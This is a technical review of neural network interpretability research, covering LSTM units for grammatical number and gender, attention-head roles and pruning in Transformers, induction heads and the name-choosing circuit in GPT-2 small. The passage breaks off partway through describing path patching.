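Every step multiplies the signal by a gate value. In the worked example of "the boys near the car", a small change in the candidate value at "boys" is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.95³ × 0.9 × 0.72, or about 0.50, by the time it reaches the last hidden activation. The same change at "car" is multiplied by 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.72, or about 0.03. The candidate values and the cell carry grammatical number, and the gates regulate how much of it gets through.

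Lu and colleagues tested how important the path is by "compressing" the network. They left the candidate values at chosen nouns unchanged and fixed all other gates and candidate values at their average over the sentences. They used averages rather than zeros because a gate set to zero is shut. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs, where guessing would score 50%.

| What still varies from sentence to sentence | the boy near the car | the boy near the cars | the boys near the car | the boys near the cars | Average |
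|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (full model) | 95 | 74 | 80 | 97 | 87 |
| Only the subject's path | 71 | 75 | 69 | 68 | 70 |
| Everything except the subject's path | 77 | 36 | 24 | 66 | 51 |
| Everything except the second noun's path | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| Only the two nouns' paths | 93 | 64 | 40 | 76 | 68 |

Without the subject's path, the network performs at chance overall and tends to make the verb agree with the second noun. With only that path, it gets 70% right, so the path accounts for much of the network's accuracy but cannot replace the rest of the network. The full model gets 87% right, below the 2019 average of 94% on the same four sentence types, and the paper does not explain the gap.

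Because all the sentences have the same word order, fixing a gate at its average for each position preserves how the gate normally changes from word to word. The average input gate at the subject's position is an average over subjects, and the average forget gate at "near" reflects what the network normally does there. The 70% score measures how well the network does with a fixed schedule of gate values.

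The last row of the table suggests that adjusting the gates to each sentence also matters. When only the candidate values at the two nouns vary, accuracy on "the boys near the car" falls from 80% to 40%. Fixed gates seem to let in too much information from the attractor, although this test also froze the candidate values at the other words.

Attractors do not seem to weaken the subject's signal. The main path's share for a singular subject is 0.10 whether the second noun is "car" or "cars", and for a plural subject it is 0.05 in both cases. The second noun sends its own number along the same kind of path, which favors the correct verb when the two nouns match in number and the wrong verb when they differ. Removing that path therefore makes the model more accurate. This fits the informal observation in the 2019 study that the number units usually held the right number even when the network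 predicted the wrong verb.

### Do units 776 and 988 deserve their labels?

Next, Lu and colleagues split the second-layer cell part of the main path into 650 paths, one for each LSTM unit. The two units that consistently had the most attribution are the two that Lakretz and colleagues had found by ablation. Lu and colleagues count the second layer from 0, so their unit 125 is unit 776 (the plural unit) and their unit 337 is unit 988 (the singular unit). Their sentence matching the units lists the pairs in the opposite order, which would swap the labels.

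Lu and colleagues dispute the labels themselves, however. Both units ranked above nearly all others for singular and plural subjects alike, whereas ablation had suggested that each matters for only one number. They suspect that zero was the wrong replacement value in the ablation, because the network may not represent "no number" as zero.

Both results can be right, because they compare the unit's activation with different baselines. Suppose the singular unit's hidden activation is −0.76 after a singular subject, 0 after a plural one and −0.38 after a number-neutral one (these values are invented). Zeroing the unit changes a lot after a singular subject and nothing after a plural one. But compared with the neutral noun, the activation moves by 0.38 in either case, so the unit gets the same attribution for both. The name "singular unit" therefore describes when the unit is active, but the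 unit also matters after plural subjects, because an activation of 0 indicates that the subject is plural.

The rankings also cannot show whether one of the two units contributes more for a given grammatical number, because the researchers excluded each unit from the other's comparison.

A second disagreement concerns sentences such as "the boy greets", where the verb directly follows the subject. Lu and colleagues say that the same two units are the only important ones here. In the earlier ablations, zeroing either unit barely affected agreement in these sentences, while zeroing the ten short-range number units together made it worse. The attribution may show that the two long-range units contribute, and the ablation may show that other units can compensate for their loss. The claim that only these two units matter is too strong, because the analysis by unit covers a single path, which carries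 less than half of the positive attribution even in these sentences.

### Singular and masculine by default

The English network still chose the singular verb in about half of the sentences with subjects like "the boy near the cars" when its singular unit was set to zero. In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) found that the network's constants may be the source of those singular predictions.

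Each gate and candidate value adds a constant, $b$ in the LSTM equations, to its weighted sum. Jumelet and colleagues call these constants intercepts. Their method, generalised contextual decomposition, extends a 2018 method by W. James Murdoch and colleagues. It splits every cell and hidden activation into a part due to a chosen phrase, such as the subject, and a part due to everything else, then carries both parts forward to the verb scores.

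The sigmoid and tanh functions make this difficult because the effect of one input depends on the others. Jumelet and colleagues use the Shapley value, which averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs can be added. For example, suppose a candidate value's weighted sum is 3, with 1 from the subject and 2 from the earlier words. The final value is tanh(3) ≈ 0.995. The subject contributes 0.76 if it is added first but only 0.03 if it is added second, so its average contribution is about 0.40. The earlier words contribute the remaining 0.60 or so.

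When a gate multiplies a stored value, the researchers also have to decide which words to credit for the result. They credit the subject with content that comes from the subject, even when other words set the gate, but not with other words' content when the subject sets the gate. They reason that the subject determines the verb's form, while the words between the subject and the verb determine when that information should surface. Lu and colleagues measured a similar division of roles, but the method here assumes it from the start.

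The next table gives the percentage of correct verbs for the whole network, for the subject's contribution alone and for the intercepts' contribution alone.

| Words before the verb | Whole network | Subject's part | Intercepts' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 |

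The intercepts alone favour the singular almost every time. For plural subjects, the subject's contribution alone does better than the whole network. For singular subjects it sometimes does worse, as on "the boy greets", where it gets 73.3% right and the whole network gets 100%. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the network predicts the singular by default and needs evidence from the subject to predict a plural verb.

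Verb frequency does not explain this default, because the plural verbs from these tests occurred more than five times as often as the singular ones in the training text. The output layer's constants, one for each word, also favour plural verbs on average, so the constants inside the LSTM layers evidently favour singular ones. Lakretz and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both attributed differences between singular and plural subjects to the higher frequency of plural forms, which is at best an incomplete explanation.

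The finding of a default partly concerns the gates, because each gate has an intercept, but it does not identify a particular gate unit. The calculation pools the intercepts of all three gates and the candidate values in both layers, along with the network's initial state. How much of the intercepts' contribution gets through also depends on the sentence.

The sizes of the effects also depend on the method. In an earlier version of the analysis, the researchers always put the intercept first instead of averaging over all orders. With the intercepts' interactions excluded, the network then chose the correct verb 14.3% of the time on "the boy near the cars", compared with 60.5% in the final version. The default appeared in both versions, but 60.5% is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that the network without intercepts strongly prefers plural verbs.

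Jumelet and colleagues found a similar default for pronouns, using sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because he/she". The network gave "he" a higher score than "she" in 58.6% of the sentences with a male subject and female object, and in 37.0% of those with the genders reversed. The intercepts always contributed more to the score for "he". The output constant alone, 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", multiplies the odds of "he" over "she" by about five. Even when both people had stereotypically female jobs, the network gave "he" the higher score in 84.6% of sentences.

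In this case the default is also the more common form, since "he" occurred nearly four times as often as "she" in the training text. A default can therefore match the majority form for one feature and the minority form for another. Defaults also vary between languages and tasks. The 20 Italian networks that Lakretz and colleagues studied defaulted to the singular but showed no default gender for adjectives.

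### Gender units in eight French networks

If a network predicts the masculine by default, damaging the units that store gender should reduce its accuracy more for feminine nouns than for masculine ones. French suits this test because every noun has a gender and adjectives agree with it. *Do LSTMs See Gender?* had already reported in 2022 that French LSTMs of the same size keep their accuracy on gender agreement as more gender-neutral words separate the noun from the agreeing word. That test measured only the networks' predictions.

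In *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) looked for the units responsible for gender agreement. They trained eight networks on French Wikipedia, each with two layers of 650 units, and ablated each unit in turn. Their tests included adjectives, as in "la robe avec le sac est bleue" ("the dress with the bag is blue"), and past participles, as in "la robe est tombée" ("the dress fell"). Up to 11 words separated the noun from the word that had to agree with it, and some sentences contained an attractor of the other gender.

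In some sentences with an attractor, ablating one unit lowered accuracy by more than 40%. Across distances and attractors, performance fell to near chance. The same units mattered for both adjectives and participles, which suggests that they store gender in a form that does not depend on one kind of agreement. The paper lists these critical units:

| Training seed | Input and output embeddings | Critical units |
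|---|---|---|
| 528 | separate | 870, 958, 1098 |
| 1571 | separate | 914, 1013 |
| 704 | separate | 863, 1012 |
| 220 | separate | 937 |
| 73 | separate | 1269 |
| 528 | shared | 1174 |
| 704 | shared | 930, 1262 |
| 73 | shared | 764, 768 |

Each network has one to three critical units, although the abstract gives the range as one to five. No unit index appears twice, even where two networks have the same seed (the number that sets the random starting weights) and differ in whether they share embeddings.

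Unit numbers should be expected to differ between networks. Swapping two LSTM units in a layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's predictions unchanged, so a unit's number is arbitrary. The starting weights and the course of training determine which unit takes on which job. The finding that unit 776 stores the plural therefore applies only to one trained English network. Other networks can repeat only the general pattern, such as a few critical units whose input gates open at the subject. The French indices are all above 650, which would place the units in the second layer under the numbering used for the English network.

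In the first network in the table, which Sukumaran and colleagues describe most fully, unit 1098 mattered for gender with both singular and plural nouns, but unit 870 mattered mainly with plural ones. The pattern was simpler in the Italian network of Gulordava and colleagues, where unit 815 had the strongest effect on number and a separate unit, 1100, mattered for gender.

Sukumaran and colleagues call unit 958 a syntax unit because ablating it hurt agreement over longer distances or past an attractor. The English study instead identified syntax units by their weight in predicting syntactic depth. The French label is therefore weaker evidence of what the unit represents, since losing any unit that helps to store gender could also hurt the harder sentences.

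The researchers plotted the input gates, forget gates, cells and hidden activations of these units. They report that the gender units became active at the noun and kept its gender until the agreeing word, often through a sustained cell value. This matches the storage pattern in the English and Italian networks. The researchers did not ablate the gates separately, so the evidence that particular gates protect gender is still indirect.

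Ablation hurt agreement with feminine nouns far more than with masculine nouns, as the default account predicts. Sukumaran and colleagues also suggest that the network may store the masculine redundantly across many units. Zeroing one unit at a time cannot distinguish these explanations, but removing more and more gender units could. Agreement with masculine nouns should remain largely intact if the masculine needs no storage, but accuracy should eventually fall if several units store it, as it did for both genders in Italian. The conference abstract gives few exact accuracies, so the size of the asymmetry is hard to judge.

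### Units that reach many gates

Unit 1150, the English syntax unit, has unusually large weights to the forget and input gates of both number units. In the December 2020 preprint *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey asked whether it is one of several such units. They studied the same English network without starting from a grammatical task.

First they measured how long each second-layer unit stays sensitive to earlier text. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* that break at ", and", and ran the network on each with its original first part and with 30 random replacements from elsewhere in the novel. The words after the break were identical, so any difference in a unit's activity came from the earlier text. The unit's timescale is the number of words it takes for that difference to fall by half. They describe the method in terms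 of cell values but the results in terms of hidden units.

About 70% of the units had timescales under three words, and about 13% had timescales over seven. Unit 1150 had a timescale of about seven words. The two number units had timescales of about three, which is surprisingly short for units that carry number over long distances. The use of ", and" as the break may explain this, because a new clause with its own subject often follows, and a number unit should then replace the number it was storing. A short timescale in this test therefore does not show that a unit cannot store information for longer. When the break was a full stop, most units had timescales near 0.

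Chien and colleagues then examined the weights from each unit's hidden activation to the input and forget gates of other units. Unit 1150 had the largest number of exceptionally strong weights in the layer, mostly to units with medium or long timescales. It therefore influences the gates of more than the two number units. Across the layer, units with longer timescales tended to have more strong weights to gates, but timescale accounted for only about a tenth of the variation (correlation 0.31).

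Keeping only the strongest connections, they found a group of nine "controller" units, each linked to at least five others. They also identified ten "integrator" units, which have long timescales but a weight pattern close to the layer's average. They then ablated each group and measured the change in the probability of the correct next word on Wikipedia text, compared with ablating the same number of random second-layer units.

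Across all words, ablating the controllers did much more damage than ablating random units (a standardised difference of 4.85), while ablating the integrators did less. At the last word of a sentence, ablating the integrators did slightly more damage than ablating random units (0.34), and ablating the controllers did less. Chien and colleagues conclude that controllers support prediction in general and integrators help when a long stretch of context matters. The evidence for the controllers is stronger, because the integrators' effect was small.

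Neither result shows that controllers work by setting gates, because ablating a unit also removes what it sends to candidate values and to the output layer. A direct test would cut only the weights from controllers to gates. The analysis also leaves out the weights to output gates, as the 2019 study did, so it cannot show which units control when a stored value is released.

The link between timescale and gate connections appeared again in the character-level LSTM of Hahn and Baroni (a correlation of 0.24), but that network had no clear integrators. The link did not appear in a word-level LSTM with 100 units per layer (−0.05) or in a GRU with 650 (−0.10). Both networks were much worse language models than the original. The GRU had a perplexity of 118, compared with 52 for the original LSTM (perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between). Poorer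 training could therefore explain the lack of a link as easily as the difference in size or design could.

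## Attention heads with positional, syntactic and copying roles

A Transformer has no gates or cells like those of the number units, so early studies examined its attention patterns and named heads after the words they attended to. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) studied a version of BERT with 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. BERT is a Transformer that reads a whole passage at once and learns mainly by filling in hidden words. The study measured only the attention patterns, not what the heads copy.

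### What BERT's heads attend to

Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). Four heads gave more than half of their attention weight, on average, to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next one. Some heads, mostly in the lower layers, spread their weight so widely that usually no single word received more than 10%.

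In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, over half of all attention went to a marker that the input format places at the end of each paragraph. An even spread would have given the marker about 1/64. Clark and colleagues suspect that attending to the marker is how a head does nothing when its role does not apply to the current word, since its weights must still add up to 1. For example, one head links direct objects to their verbs, but when the current word is not a noun, it attends mostly to the marker. From layer 5 onwards, the gradient of the model's error with respect to these weights is also very small, so changing them slightly would hardly affect the output, even where they are large.

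Clark and colleagues looked for grammar in attention heads by using each head as a classifier that needed no training. Given a word, the head's prediction was the other word that received the most weight. They compared these predictions with *Wall Street Journal* sentences labelled with grammatical relations, such as which verb an object belongs to. The baseline always chose the word at a fixed distance from the given word, using the distance that worked best for each relation.

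| Relation | Best head (layer-head) | Accuracy | Fixed-distance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary and its verb | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Possessive and its noun | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Preposition and its object | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
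| Subject and its verb | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

No head handles syntax as a whole, but several are very good at one relation. The result for subjects, the relation that the LSTM number units are involved in, is only 13 points above the baseline. Head 4-10 is the best head for two relations in the table, so a head can have more than one role.

Head 5-4 links mentions of the same person or thing. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for choosing the nearest mention with the same main word and 69% for a system of hand-written rules.

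Clark and colleagues also trained a diagnostic classifier on the attention weights of all 144 heads together with word embeddings. It found the correct grammatical parent for 77% of words, compared with 58% for a classifier using only embeddings and the distances between words, and 30% for one using attention from a BERT with mostly random weights. Much of the syntactic information is therefore spread over many heads.

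They did not ablate any heads, so their results do not show that BERT relies on these patterns. They say they wanted to find out what the model had learned, and they consider a head that has learned a relation interesting even if a given task does not use it.

### Positional, syntactic and rare-word heads in translation

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues also studied which heads a model needs. They trained Transformers to translate English into Russian, German or French, and examined the encoder, which reads the English sentence and has 48 heads, eight in each of six layers.

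The researchers first estimated how much each head contributed to the score of the predicted word, by passing that score backwards through the network and dividing it among the components that produced it. In each layer, a few heads contributed far more than the others. The researchers then inspected attention patterns, mainly those of the heads that contributed most, and identified three roles.

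Positional heads give their largest weight to the same neighbour, either the previous or the next token, at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads find a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than a baseline that always picks the token at a fixed distance. In each model, a single first-layer head attends to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, this head gave its largest weight to the rarest token in 66% of sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%, counting only sentences whose rarest token was outside the 500 most common.

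The training text affected how well heads learned a syntactic relation. In the English-Russian model trained on subtitles, the best head for finding a verb's subject was right 77% of the time, against a baseline of 45%. In the model trained on news and similar text, the best head was right 45% of the time, against a baseline of 35%. Voita and colleagues suggest that the subject is more important for choosing a verb form in subtitles, which contain many more subjects like "I" and "you", but they did not test this.

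To find out whether the remaining heads mattered, they multiplied each head's output by a number $g_i$ between 0 and 1, which they call a gate. Unlike an LSTM gate, $g_i$ does not depend on the input. It is a learned setting for the whole head, and the same setting applies to every sentence. They then trained the model further with a penalty on the expected number of open gates:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i P(g_i \neq 0)$$

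A larger $\lambda$ closes more heads. The gates vary randomly during this training, but nearly all end up fully open or fully closed. The researchers kept the decoder, which writes the translation, fixed so that it could not take over the functions of removed encoder heads.

On the news data, 10 of the 48 encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model, which scored about 29.6. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. On subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU. A subtitle model with 17 heads left still had heads with every role Voita and colleagues had identified. They conclude that the specialised heads are the most important.

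Two features of the design weaken this conclusion. The researchers looked for roles mainly in heads they had already ranked as important, so some link between role and importance was to be expected. Some positional heads also began to track syntactic relations during pruning, so a head that survives with a syntactic role may not have had it in the original model.

### Why retraining changes the answer

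Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from an English-French translation model with 16 heads per layer and from a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did not retrain either model afterwards.

Removing the translation model's 96 encoder heads one at a time changed BLEU significantly in only eight cases, and four of those were improvements. The largest drop was 0.53, from a baseline of 36.05. When heads were removed cumulatively from the whole model, starting with those that scored lowest on a form of gradient attribution, the translation model lost 20% of its heads and BERT lost 40% before performance dropped noticeably. Beyond that, it fell sharply.

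These figures seem to contradict those of Voita and colleagues, who removed 79% of the encoder heads with almost no loss in performance. The closest comparison is between results for the encoder alone.

| | Voita and colleagues | Michel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into | Russian | French |
| Encoder heads at the start | 48 | 96 |
| Training during or after removal | yes | no |
| Encoder heads left | 10 (21%) | about 20% |
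| BLEU | 0.15 below the full model | about 30, from 36.05 |

The models and texts differ, but retraining probably explains most of the gap. It can even reverse which heads seem to matter. If two heads both copy the subject's number and the model needs only one, removing either without retraining does little damage, so both look unimportant. With retraining and a penalty on open heads, the model may close one and depend on the other, which then looks essential. If a single head does a job that other heads could learn, removing it without retraining does a lot of damage. With retraining, another head learns the job, so the original looks dispensable.

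Pruning with retraining shows how few heads a model needs after it adapts, while removing heads without retraining is better evidence about how the trained model works.

Removing heads from a trained model does not show how many heads it needs in order to learn. Voita and colleagues pruned a trained model from 144 heads to 26, and it scored 28.90, while a model trained from the start with the same 26 heads scored 28.41. Michel and colleagues removed heads from a smaller model at different points in training. During the first two passes through the training data, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed. From the tenth pass, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85 to 90% of the original score. A model may need many heads early in training and fewer later.

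None of these studies compares the roles of BERT's heads with their importance. Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time from a BERT model fine-tuned for a specific task, but they did not link the results to grammatical roles. It is unclear how removing the direct-object head would affect BERT.

### Induction heads on a repeated sequence

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes induction heads as heads that continue a repeated pattern by copying. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head raises the score of B as the next word.

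The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. In the sequence "lamp seven oak river lamp", the words are random, so knowledge of English does not help predict the next one.

| Position | Word | Previous word, copied here by the earlier head | Matches a search for "lamp"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | none | no |
| 2 | seven | lamp | yes |
| 3 | oak | seven | no |
| 4 | river | oak | no |
| 5 | lamp | river | no |

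First, a head in an earlier layer attends from every position to the one before it and copies that word into the residual stream. The residual stream at "seven" then also encodes that the previous word was "lamp".

In a later layer, the induction head forms its query at the second "lamp" and its keys from the copied information. The query therefore matches the key at position 2, right after the first "lamp". The head copies "seven" from there, which raises the score of "seven" as the next token. If "seven" does come next, the same steps predict "oak".

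A single attention layer could not do this with these keys, because before any attention takes place, the residual stream at "seven" contains only that word and its position. The earlier head is a positional head like those in BERT and the translation models. On its own it seems to do little, but the induction head depends on it for its keys. (Heads can also alter other heads' queries.)

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, find induction heads by feeding a model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again. A head's induction score is the share of its attention that goes from each token in the second half to the token that followed its first occurrence. The score depends only on the attention pattern, so it does not measure whether the head copies anything.

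Yin and Steinhardt also summarise evidence from training by Olsson and colleagues, who studied small attention-only Transformers with one to three layers. Induction heads appeared at the same point in training as an improvement in in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text in the prompt without any change to the weights. They measured this ability as the difference between the model's prediction error at the 50th token and at the 500th. The shared timing alone does not show that the heads caused the improvement, but removing them also made this measure worse.

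The evidence is strongest for very small models. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, notes that the explanation covers models with only two attention layers and leaves out the feed-forward layers that ordinary Transformers have.

### Heads that carry the task

In-context learning can also mean inferring a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, such as completing "hot → cold, tall → short, big →" with "small". An induction head is not much help here because "big" has not appeared before, and matching the arrow would lead the head to copy "cold" or "short".

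Other researchers had found heads whose output seems to represent the task itself, such as "give the opposite". Yin and Steinhardt call them function-vector heads. To score a head, they average its output over many prompts that demonstrate a task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and replace the head's output with the average. The head's score is how much this raises the probability the model gives to the correct answer. It measures the effect of the head's output, whereas the induction score measures only where the head attends.

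One study compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters. In seven models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. The two scores are still related, since function-vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction.

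The overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads affects ablation results. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top induction heads by replacing their outputs with their averages, accuracy on tasks with ten examples fell more than when they ablated random heads. But when they left the top 2% of function-vector heads untouched, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy no more than ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a great deal.

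The result reversed on the older measure, the difference in prediction error between early and late tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads had the larger effect, although the gap narrowed as model size increased. Olsson and colleagues had therefore measured a real ability, but a different one from learning a task from examples.

In the smallest model, both kinds of head had similar effects on learning from examples, but function-vector heads became relatively more important as models grew. All 12 models are small by current standards, so the trend may not continue in today's largest models.

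Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads during training. Their induction scores rose early and then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They speculate that induction is an easier mechanism that helps the model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism. The role a researcher finds for a head may therefore depend on when in training they examine it.

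### Brackets solved without a visible stack

These role names all rely at least partly on attention patterns. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, tested how much can be learned from such patterns, using a task with a known solution. The models had to predict closing brackets in sequences with two kinds of bracket. After "[ (" the only valid closing bracket is ")", and after "[" it is "]".

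The standard method for matching brackets uses a stack, which stores each opening bracket and removes it when the matching closing bracket appears. The last opening bracket left on the stack determines which type of closing bracket can come next. A Transformer that worked this way might attend to the most recent unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had found heads that did.

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers with one head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, nested at most four deep. All the models predicted the last bracket with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their second-layer attention patterns did not look like a stack. The patterns also varied with the random starting weights. On one test sequence, the average squared difference between two models' patterns was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for patterns generated at random.

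They also proved that a model can solve the task with the same attention weight on every earlier bracket. This works if the vectors that the head copies from a matching pair cancel out:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{open}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{close}} = 0$$

In the string "[()", the vectors for "(" and ")" add up to zero, leaving the vector for "[", from which a feed-forward layer predicts "]". The first layer has to supply each bracket's type and depth so that the right pairs cancel. Models trained with their attention weights fixed to be equal scored above 99%. Their attention patterns contained no information about brackets, because the value vectors and the feed-forward layer carried out the computation.

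This is strong evidence against inferring a model's algorithm from its attention patterns alone, and *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026), a survey of attention methods, reaches the same general conclusion. The evidence does not undermine descriptions of where BERT's syntactic heads attend. Their attention matches grammatical relations far more often than position alone would explain, and Wen and colleagues say that interpretable patterns can emerge.

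Their models were also tiny and had not fully learned the rule. Accuracy was far from perfect on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, but it improved with an added training penalty that encouraged matching pairs to cancel.

### Checking a 2026 review against the original papers

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the case for intervening on heads instead of only observing them. They conclude that heads are specialised and highly redundant, that heads with interpretable patterns are often dispensable, and that important heads may be hard to interpret. Their descriptions of several cited findings do not match the original papers.

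| Kadem and Zheng | Original paper |
|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues showed that 70 to 90% of BERT's heads are removable with minimal loss | Performance dropped sharply after the removal of about 40% |
| Voita and colleagues found positional heads among the least important | Positional heads were largely the same as the most important heads |
| Voita and colleagues ablated 48 heads in turn, and 17 caused substantial drops | They used relevance scores and learned gates; 17 is the number of heads left in one pruned model |
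| Voita and colleagues showed that backup heads activate only under ablation | The paper does not report backup heads |
| Clark and colleagues traced a hierarchy of syntax from layer 2 to layer 12 and confirmed it by ablation | They did no ablation, and the best head for determiners was in layer 8 |

The review's figure of 70 to 90% would more fairly describe encoder pruning with retraining. Its claim that interpretable heads are often dispensable is weaker than it appears, because Voita and colleagues, one of its main sources, reported the opposite. According to the review, removing induction heads impairs learning from examples, but in the larger models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, it did so only when function-vector heads were also removed.

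Other evidence, including the bracket models, still supports the general warning that a head's attention pattern can be a poor guide to its function. Clark and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace (2019), who found that researchers can often change attention weights substantially without changing a model's predictions.

Kadem and Zheng also report that, more recently, Basile and colleagues (2025) reduced toxic output by 34 to 51% by suppressing 32 heads. If the original paper confirms this, the result would be better evidence for those heads' roles than an attention pattern, because suppressing them changed the specific behaviour that their label predicts.

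Two theoretical papers suggest why specialisation and redundancy can occur together. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified model in which only some tokens matter. It reports that with modified attention functions, which let irrelevant heads reduce their weights, the model needs about one head per hidden feature and the rest can be removed. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that dividing a layer's keys among several heads reduces interference between relations, up to the point where each head's keys become too small. It also cites work by Nam and colleagues (2025) in which the same head can help or interfere depending on the context. A ranking of heads by importance may therefore hold only for the task used to measure it.

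## How queries direct attention heads in two Transformer circuits

In an induction circuit, an earlier head changes the keys that a later head compares with its query. Earlier heads can also change the query, because queries and keys are both computed from the residual stream. Researchers have traced this effect on queries most fully in a circuit that chooses between two names. They have also traced subject-verb agreement in Transformers, but they know more about what the heads carry there than about what directs them.

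### Writing into a later head's query

Because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, a query is a sum of parts, each multiplied by $W_Q$. One part comes from the word's embedding and the others from the earlier heads and feed-forward layers. Ignoring layer normalisation and the scaling factor, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j = (W_Q \mathbf{e}_i) \cdot \mathbf{k}_j + \sum_{c} (W_Q \mathbf{r}_{c,i}) \cdot \mathbf{k}_j$$

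where $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the embedding and $\mathbf{r}_{c,i}$ is what an earlier component $c$ added at position $i$. Each earlier head adds its own positive or negative amount to the later head's score for every position. Elhage and colleagues call this Q-composition, and use the names K-composition and V-composition for cases in which the earlier head changes the later head's keys or values.

In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a head that attends from the last word to names might give "Mary" and both occurrences of "John" scores of 4, and the other 11 tokens scores of 0 (these numbers are invented). The softmax then gives each name a weight of 0.31. If an earlier head adds something to the query that lowers the score of each "John" by 3, the weight on "Mary" rises to 0.77 and the weight on each "John" falls to 0.04.

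The score for "Mary" is 4 in both cases, but its weight rises because the scores of the other words fall and the weights have to add up to 1. An earlier head can therefore direct a later one to a word by lowering the scores of the alternatives.

### Which name comes next?

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found an arrangement of this kind in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They studied sentences like the one above, where the next word should be "Mary", the person who receives the drink. A model can solve this task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

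The model gave the correct name a higher score than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The average lead was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, because the model also gave some probability to words other than the two names. This may be why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on this task. That accuracy seems to count only sentences where the model predicted the right next word, whereas Wang and colleagues only compared the two names. Their circuit explains the choice between "Mary" and "John", but not why the model sometimes prefers a different kind of word.

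The circuit has 26 heads. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both numbers counted from 0.

| Kind of head | Heads | Where it acts | What it mainly attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| Subject-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
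| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies |

At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has already occurred, and where. The induction heads provide the same information by attending to "went", where the previous-token heads have copied the word before it, "John".

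At the final "to", the subject-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and copy information from it to that position. The name-mover heads' queries at that position then match "Mary" better than either "John", so these heads give "Mary" an average weight of 0.59 and raise its score as the next word.

The negative name-mover heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident, since confident mistakes produce a high training loss.

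To test whether the name-mover heads copy names, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended only to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

### Evidence that inhibition works through queries

GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the keys at "Mary" and the first "John" depend only on text that comes before any name is repeated, and they can't show that "John" is the repeated name. A query formed at the end of the sentence can include that information.

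Wang and colleagues tested the queries with a method they call path patching, which changes only the signal from one head to another. For each sentence they made a second version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". To test whether head 7.9 affects the name-mover heads' queries, they would

1. run the model on both versions and record the activations;
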